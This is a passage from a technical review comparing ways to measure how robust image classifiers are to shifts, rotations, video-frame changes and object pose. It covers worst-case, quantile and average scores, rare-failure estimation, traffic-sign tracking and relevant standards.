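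Training with random transformations reduced the average loss by 58% and the worst-case loss by 64%, so the choice of $q$ doesn't affect which network looks better. The choice does matter for pixel noise, where an adversarially trained network had a higher average loss than the ordinary one (0.73 compared with 0.45) but a far lower worst-case loss (1.4 compared with 18.1). The adversarially trained network already had the lower loss at $q = 10$.

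Scores at high $q$ are hard to estimate because they depend on rare, large losses that random draws tend to miss. Rice and colleagues instead use a random walk that increasingly favours high-loss transformations. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses recorded during the walk. For the ordinary network at $q = 1000$, plain random sampling gave 3.865 and the walk gave 4.889.

This comparison favors the walk, which tried roughly 20 times as many transformations. Both methods used 500 recorded losses, but the walk took 20 steps before recording each one. The extra attempts alone may explain some of the difference.

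### Allowing a small share of failures

A score at $q = 10$ has no everyday meaning. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, raise this objection to Rice and colleagues' scale and propose a measure with a parameter that is easier to interpret. A picture passes if the classifier is correct for all but a share $\rho$ of the allowed perturbations:

$$\text{quantile accuracy}(\rho) = P_x\Big( P_T\big[f(T(x)) = y\big] \ge 1-\rho \Big).$$

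Replacing the correct label with the original prediction gives a version for invariance, the share of pictures with $s(x) \le \rho$. At $\rho = 0$ this is worst-case consistency. The area under the whole curve, from $\rho = 0$ to $\rho = 1$, is

$$\int_0^1 P\big(s(x) \le \rho\big)\, d\rho = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

which is ordinary consistency. In the earlier example with 40 fragile pictures out of 100, the curve stays at 60% until $\rho$ reaches 12.5% and then jumps to 100%. If five pictures fail everywhere, it stays at 95% until the very end. The two collections have the same area under the curve, but the curves look completely different.

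Robey and colleagues also train networks for this measure by minimising the average loss over the worst fraction of random perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use pixel noise, and the accuracies, in percent, show how much the measures can differ.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Random noise | Quantile accuracy, $\rho = 1\%$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
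| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The network with the highest quantile accuracy also has the lowest worst-case accuracy. For most images, over 99% of random noise patterns don't cause a misclassification, but a search nearly always finds one that does.

A proof for a simple two-class problem shows that the loss in ordinary accuracy vanishes as the number of dimensions grows if any fixed share of failures is tolerated, but not if every failure is ruled out. This result reveals little about geometric transformations, which have only between one and about six parameters, because rare failures take up a larger part of such a small space. Among the 360 shifts of up to 9 pixels, a tolerance of 1% allows three failures.

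Quantile scores also need more samples than averages do, because the tester has to judge each picture separately. Suppose a picture should pass only if at most 1% of transformations change the classifier's prediction, and the tester tries 100 random transformations per picture and allows one change. A picture whose prediction changes under 2% of transformations still passes about 40% of the time. For whole-pixel shifts, the tester can avoid this error by trying every shift.

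The largest comparison so far is Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *PRBench* (2025), which covers 229 trained models and 13 training methods. It measures both worst-case accuracy and the probability of a correct prediction under random perturbations. In most cases, adversarial training improved both scores more than methods designed to raise that probability did, though it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, however, adversarial training comes second on quantile accuracy.

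PRBench defines its perturbations as small changes to pixel values, so its ranking of training methods may not hold for geometric transformations. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training against such pixel changes gave little or no protection from rotations and shifts. PRBench also describes its score as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, but the formula counts correct predictions, so the score doesn't measure invariance.

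### Estimating very rare failures

The share of transformations that change the label can be too small to estimate by random sampling. If one transformation in a million changes the label, a tester needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate such probabilities in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* with multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The method uses a margin, the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. The margin is negative while the label holds and reaches zero when it changes.

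Applied to transformations, the method works as follows:

1. Draw many random transformations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest margins, which are the nearest to a failure, and note the lowest margin among them.
3. Copy the survivors until the original number is restored, then move each copy by a random walk that may not fall below that margin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the transformations change the label.

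Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last factor is the share of the final set that changes the label. If that share is 40% after six rounds, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.4$, or four in ten million. The procedure stops and returns zero if the estimate falls below a preset limit.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties the network should satisfy, 172 have at least one violation. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling agreed with splitting on the more common violations but missed the eight rarest, even with ten billion draws and three minutes per property. Their image experiments, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, used pixel noise.

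For whole-pixel shifts of up to 9 pixels, the smallest possible change share above zero is 1 in 360, so counting the changes is simpler than splitting. Splitting is more useful for continuous ranges with many parameters, such as Fawzi and Frossard's cell-by-cell distortions, where no grid is fine enough. It works best if the margin rises gradually towards a failure, since each round starts from the near misses of the one before. Engstrom and colleagues found many separate peaks in the loss, and the search could miss a narrow one far from the other near misses. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that if an adversary chooses the input, a failure too rare for their method to detect can still matter, and the distance to the nearest failure may be more useful to measure.

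## Which measurement reflects risk in use

Suppose an app labels 10,000 photographs, each of a different object, and has a 1% chance of failing on each one. The expected number of failures is 100, because expected values add whether or not the failures are independent. If every failure does about the same harm, the operator can predict the total harm from an average-case score alone.

This prediction holds only if each transformation is as common in the test as it is in use. The two invented classifiers had change shares of 10% and 60% when all shifts of up to 5 pixels counted equally. If nine in ten shifts are only 1 or 2 pixels long, these shares become 22.5% and 10%, and Classifier 2 is the safer choice.

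A worst-case score requires a range of transformations but not how often each one occurs. This is an advantage when someone can choose the pose, because they will pick harmful poses even if those are normally rare. It also helps when a single failure would be very serious and nobody knows how often unusual transformations occur. But a tilt that occurs once in ten years counts as much as one that occurs every minute. A classifier with a worst-case consistency of 70% could change its label on anywhere from almost none to nearly 30% of the pictures it receives in practice.

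### One object seen many times

A camera that follows an object gives the classifier many chances to fail on it. If each view has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 30 views is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%. If the classifier instead fails on every view of 1% of the objects and never on the others, the chance is 1%. The average failure rate per view is 1% in both cases, so reporting only the average hides the difference.

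| How the failures are spread | Failure rate per view | At least one failure in 30 views | Failure in most of the 30 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object fails on 1% of views | 1% | 26% | Practically 0% |
| 10% of objects fail on 10% of views | 1% | 9.6% | Practically 0% |
| 1% of objects fail on all views | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last column shows that concentrated failures aren't always better. The classifier in the bottom row is safest for a system that acts on any single frame, while either of the others is safest for a system that takes a majority vote over all 30 views. Voting removes scattered failures but can't correct the result for an object that the classifier always gets wrong.

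The third column is the failure rate in a worst-of-30 test, so a tester who knows roughly how many views the system gets can choose the number of draws to match. Published scores also set a limit on this rate. If a share $p$ of the pictures is fragile, with an average change share of $m$, the chance of at least one label change in $n$ independent views is at most

$$p\big(1-(1-m)^n\big),$$

and it reaches this limit when all fragile pictures have the same change share. In Shifman and Weiss's test with shifts of up to 9 pixels, ResNet-50's label changed for 8.4% of randomly shifted pictures, and 30.2% of the pictures were fragile. Over ten independent views, the chance of a change is therefore between 8.4% and 29%. Neither published score gives this range without the other.

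The views a classifier sees in use are seldom independent. Two video frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so 30 consecutive frames give the classifier fewer separate chances to fail than 30 photographs taken on different days. The size of this effect has to be measured on real video.

### Neighbouring frames in ordinary video

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took 56,209 frames from YouTube videos, each showing an object from one of 23 classes. They used these frames to train and test classifiers, and added five frames before and five after each one, at 15 frames per second, for the robustness test. Their score is the probability that the classifier is right on a neighbouring frame, given that it was right on the first:

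$$P\big(f(x') = y \mid f(x) = y\big).$$

This average-case score ignores frames that the classifier misclassified to begin with. The score fell as the time between frames grew. According to the 2019 version of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, the best classifiers in this test lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used a worst-case score instead. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos in two collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, and collected up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Four trained reviewers discarded every neighbour that differed visibly from the chosen frame, for example because the camera had moved quickly or a dog's face had turned away. A classifier passes only if it is right on every remaining neighbour. The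 table gives accuracy in percent.

| | ImageNet-Vid, one frame | ImageNet-Vid, worst neighbour | YouTube-BB, one frame | YouTube-BB, worst neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 88.5 |

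ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 15 points on the first collection, so at least 22% of the frames it classified correctly had a nearly identical neighbour that it got wrong. Training on video frames raised its accuracy by 13 points, but the drop stayed the same. CLIP's accuracy fell by only about 6 points, but it still misclassified at least one in sixteen of the objects it had classified correctly when shown another frame from within a third of a second.

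Human review reduced ResNet-152's loss only slightly, from 16.2 to about 14.5 points on the first collection and from 10.0 to about 8.5 on the second, so most of the failures occur on frames that people consider equivalent. The paper's summary gives median losses of 16 and 10 points, but the second figure looks too low because most losses on YouTube-BB in the 2019 version's full list of models lie between 13 and 18 points. The only smaller losses belong to models trained on YouTube-BB frames and to one adversarially trained network, which lost 10.4 points.

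Failures in video are also heavily clustered. A classifier with an independent 2% chance of failing on each of 20 neighbours would fail at least once for about a third of the objects. On YouTube-BB, where each object is scored by its worst frame, ResNet-152 failed on at least one neighbour for only roughly 9% to 16% of the objects it had classified correctly. An appendix to the 2019 version illustrates the same point with two sets of videos that score equally on Gu and colleagues' measure but very differently on the worst-neighbour measure, because the errors fall in one video in the first set and in several in the second.

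An inaccurate classifier can also have a small loss. Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the worst frame in each neighbourhood. This cut the loss from 15.1 to 6.4 points, about the same as CLIP's, but the ResNet-50's accuracy on single frames fell from 80.8% to 36.2%.

### Synthetic shifts as a substitute for video

Few testers have labelled video from the place where their classifier will work, so a shift test would be a convenient substitute if it gave the same result. To check whether it does, Gu and colleagues trained 12 architectures both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, producing 24 models. They scored each model on video frames and on ten synthetic changes, then computed the correlation between the scores.

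| Synthetic change | Correlation with the video score |
|---|---|
| Shift | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Random pixel noise (Gaussian) | 0.65 |
| Blur | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Coarser pixels | −0.10 |

Shifts predict video robustness best, which supports using crop-shift consistency to rank models. But changes in hue and saturation predict it almost as well, and hue has little to do with movement. It is more likely that all these scores predict video robustness because they rise with accuracy. The models that started from ImageNet weights were 84% to 89% accurate and those trained from scratch 73% to 80%, so a test that only separated the two groups would already correlate well with the video score. The study doesn't report how well shifts predict video robustness among equally accurate models, and it didn't test rotation,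 scaling or tilt.

A correlation across models also doesn't show how often each model fails. A shift test might rank ten classifiers correctly but underestimate each one's failure rate on video by half, because video adds blur, lighting changes and movement in depth.

The ranking of models can also change when the labels differ. OpenCLIP was less steady than ResNet-50 in Shifman and Weiss's crop-shift test, but the original CLIP was far steadier than ResNet-50 on Shankar and colleagues' videos. OpenCLIP and the original CLIP aren't identical, but the number of labels probably explains much of the contrast. The shift test used ImageNet's 1,000 labels, many of them dog breeds, while ImageNet-Vid has 30 broad classes. A switch from one terrier breed to another therefore counts as a failure only in the shift test. A tester who wants to predict failures in use should merge any labels that the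 application treats alike.

Tests with pixel noise are a worse substitute. Gu and colleagues measured the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, between video frames 66 milliseconds apart. The average over 10,000 pairs of frames was 213. Among the pairs on which a classifier went from right to wrong, fewer than one in 10,000 had a largest change of 16 or less, a typical limit in research on adversarial noise. A guarantee that holds within that limit would cover almost none of the failures in these videos.

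### Turning the object instead of the picture

Except for Goodfellow and colleagues' video patches, all the geometric tests in the earlier sections start from a flat picture. When a camera moves around a chair, parts of the chair disappear and others come into view, and no shift, rotation or tilt of the first photograph can reproduce this change.

Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, rendered 17 detailed 3D models, rotated them around one axis at a time and tested 38 networks on the images. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower on other views than on views within 10 degrees of upright, with losses from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The best network was the Noisy Student model that also had the lowest mean flip rate on ImageNet-P. It performed very well when the whole picture rotated, which its training had included, and less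 well when only the object rotated in depth. All the networks did worst at about 90 degrees.

Turning the objects around all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When Abbas and Deny also changed the objects' size, the total loss ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the combined result by multiplying the separate accuracies. A network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones would be right on about 72% of objects that are both turned and resized. Testing each transformation separately therefore overstates how accurate a classifier will be when several occur together.

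These are average-case scores over the full circle, which includes views people rarely photograph, such as a bus from below. On 10,000 frames from real videos in which people walked around everyday objects, the same networks lost only 5.2 points on average compared with ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large collections lost almost nothing. The 5.2-point loss is the better estimate for a phone app, but the larger full-circle figure is more relevant to a car that might meet an overturned bus.

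In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people on such views. The test used 51 objects and a choice between two labels, so guessing gives 50%. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the turned objects, while the best of five pure vision networks scored 70.1%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, but the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did clearly worse on turned objects than on upright ones. The researchers had chosen nearly half of the turned views because another network, EfficientNet, misclassified them, which biases the test against networks in general. On the views that EfficientNet got right, the best vision network still scored only 82%. These models are now old, but Gemini's result shows that by 2024 a model could handle such views almost as well as people.

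People lost much of their advantage when they saw the picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. A driver or a pilot may have only a glance, so human performance with unlimited viewing time is a demanding standard for those tasks.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for failures much closer to familiar views. They rendered half a million images of objects from 11 categories, with camera positions and lighting drawn at random from fixed ranges, and trained networks on them. Then, for new images that a network classified correctly, they searched within the same ranges for a slightly different camera setting that produced an error. The search draws a batch of nearby settings, keeps those that do the most harm and draws the next batch around them, so it needs no gradients.

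| Network | Accuracy on random views | Correct images with an error nearby | Average change of camera settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% of the range |
| With Zhang's blur | 82% | 45% | 2.3% |
| With APS | 80% | 53% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.3% |

APS guarantees invariance to cyclic shifts, but a small camera movement still led to an error for more than half of the images. The two shift-invariant designs reduced the failures, but they were also more accurate, which may account for part of the improvement. The averages in the last column cover only successful searches.

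Since the camera settings come from the same ranges as in training, a test on random views already includes these errors at their true frequency. ResNet18's 25% error rate is the right estimate for someone who photographs each object once from a random position. The search also showed that most correct views have errors close by, so a camera that moves slightly could probably reach one. Madan and colleagues found no clear region of camera positions where errors were concentrated, so an operator couldn't avoid them by ruling out certain angles, as one might with the losses near 90 degrees in Abbas and Deny's test.

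The objects in this experiment had no natural colours or textures, and the networks' accuracy was low, at 58% to 82% on 11 categories. A more accurate network would probably make fewer errors near the views it classifies correctly. Madan and colleagues found similar failures near ImageNet photographs with ResNet18 and CLIP, using software that generates new viewpoints from a single picture. They give examples of these failures but no rates.

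### Traffic signs and aerial video

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compared image tests and video tests for systems that find and read traffic signs. The images and videos came from the same night-time drives in India, so the camera, roads and signs matched. The image collection leaves out frames with severe glare or blur, while the video test uses every frame. Three published systems read 84% to 90% of the signs correctly in the images and 63% to 73% in the videos. LENS-Net had the highest detection score on the images, at 94.5%, but scored 65.7% on the videos, behind YOLO-TS at 70.5%.

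It is unclear how much of this loss comes from geometry, because blur, glare, hidden signs and changing size all occur together. The combined figure is the useful one for an operator, but it isn't enough to tell whether a more shift-invariant network would help.

Mishra and colleagues also built a system that tracks each sign and stores its last five labels. Once the same label has appeared at least three times with high confidence, the system changes it only on strong evidence. They measured the flip probability along each track and label accuracy on the busiest video.

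| Version | Flip probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and voting, no locking | 2.23% | 65.2% |
| Locks the first confident label, no voting | 1.24% | 62.6% |
| Voting and locking | 0.69% | 75.3% |

The version in the middle row flips less often than the one above it but makes more errors, because it often locks in a wrong label. A developer who tuned the system by flip probability alone would have chosen it over the first version. The full system improves both scores, so in this case labels can be both steadier and more accurate, as long as the tester checks both.

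The tracking system also makes scattered errors less dangerous than a long run of wrong labels. At 71 kilometres per hour, it examines a sign about five times a second for two or three seconds, or 10 to 15 times in all. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of error, three or more of any five would be wrong less than 1% of the time, so voting would correct most errors. Voting would correct none of them if the classifier always misread the same 10% of signs. A worst-frame score would therefore exaggerate the risk from scattered errors in this system.

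Other systems must act too quickly to combine several predictions by voting. Shankar and colleagues note that smoothing labels over time causes a delay, and they cite reports that flickering classifications contributed to fatal collisions involving automated vehicles.

Camera movement is another difficulty in measuring changes between frames. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examines software that labels every pixel of a drone's video, and reports that between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. Some of these changes are correct, since a moving drone brings a different piece of ground to the same pixel. For one method, matching each pixel to the same point on the ground reduced the average over five scenes from 30.3% to 26.2%, so camera movement caused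 about an eighth of the apparent instability. Labels for whole pictures need less correction, but a tester should still check that the main object hasn't left the frame.

### What standards and rules ask for

Official documents mostly leave the choice of measure to the developer. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which suggests that worst-case evidence is relevant to that threat. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention shifts or rotations.

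The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, is more specific about methods. Part 1 (2021) describes statistical, formal and empirical approaches. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Such a proof is worst-case evidence, like the certificate in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) that covers every rotation of up to 10 degrees, and depends just as much on the choice of region.

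Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements and support them with an argument and evidence. Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, applicants define the conditions in which a system will operate and verify its stability and robustness there. A developer following either document could need average-case evidence for common conditions and worst-case evidence for dangerous ones. A consistency score from ImageNet does not prove safety under either, because it does not cover the application's images or range of movement.

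### Matching the measure to the use

For a single photograph of each object, average accuracy and consistency are the natural scores, with transformations drawn from pictures that real users took. Framing deserves particular attention. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50 on 324 versions of each ImageNet photograph, made by resizing it and cropping at nine positions. The network was right on 75.8% of the standard crops, but for 96.8% of the photographs it was right on at least one version. The second figure is a best case that an app can't achieve, because choosing the right crop requires knowing the answer. Random guessing would reach 32.4% on the same measure. Still, for at least 21% of the photographs, changing only the framing corrected a wrong label. An app that lets people retake a picture could gain some of this improvement, which a test with one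 fixed crop would miss.

For a video stream, the best test is to run the whole system, including its tracking and voting, on recorded sequences and count the objects for which it takes the wrong action. If only a classifier is available, the tester can report the share of objects with at least one failure and the length of the longest run of failures for each object. Both can be computed from the same predictions as the average. The flip probability is also useful for systems where a change of label itself causes trouble, for example by switching a warning on and off.

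When an adversary controls the pose, the test should cover every pose that person can physically produce, including turns in depth. If 5% of poses cause a failure, someone who knows nothing about the network has a 64% chance of finding one in 20 attempts. Someone who can also choose the object needs only one fragile object, so a worst-case consistency of 99% offers little protection. The tester should use the strongest search available and report how much effort went into it. The minimal transformation that causes a failure is also informative, because a guard would notice a 40-degree turn more easily than a two-degree one.

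A shared feature extractor, such as DINOv2, has no single list of labels. Shifman and Weiss point out that if its features stay the same, so does every label that a classifier computes from them, but that steady labels on one task don't guarantee steady labels on another. Their nearest-neighbour test therefore suits a supplier who doesn't know what customers will build. A plain vision transformer kept the same nearest neighbour for 71% of pictures after a random one-pixel shift, but for only 37% after every possible one-pixel shift. Many changes of neighbour won't change a customer's labels, so customers can then measure consistency using their own labels.

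Some instability in features is unavoidable. From directly above, a bucket can look like a flat disc, but a small camera movement reveals its depth. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) calls such cases accidental viewpoints and finds that models as different as CLIP and DINO encode them in similar ways. If several unrelated models become unstable at the same view, the image may be ambiguous, and a supplier can check it with human viewers before counting it as a failure.
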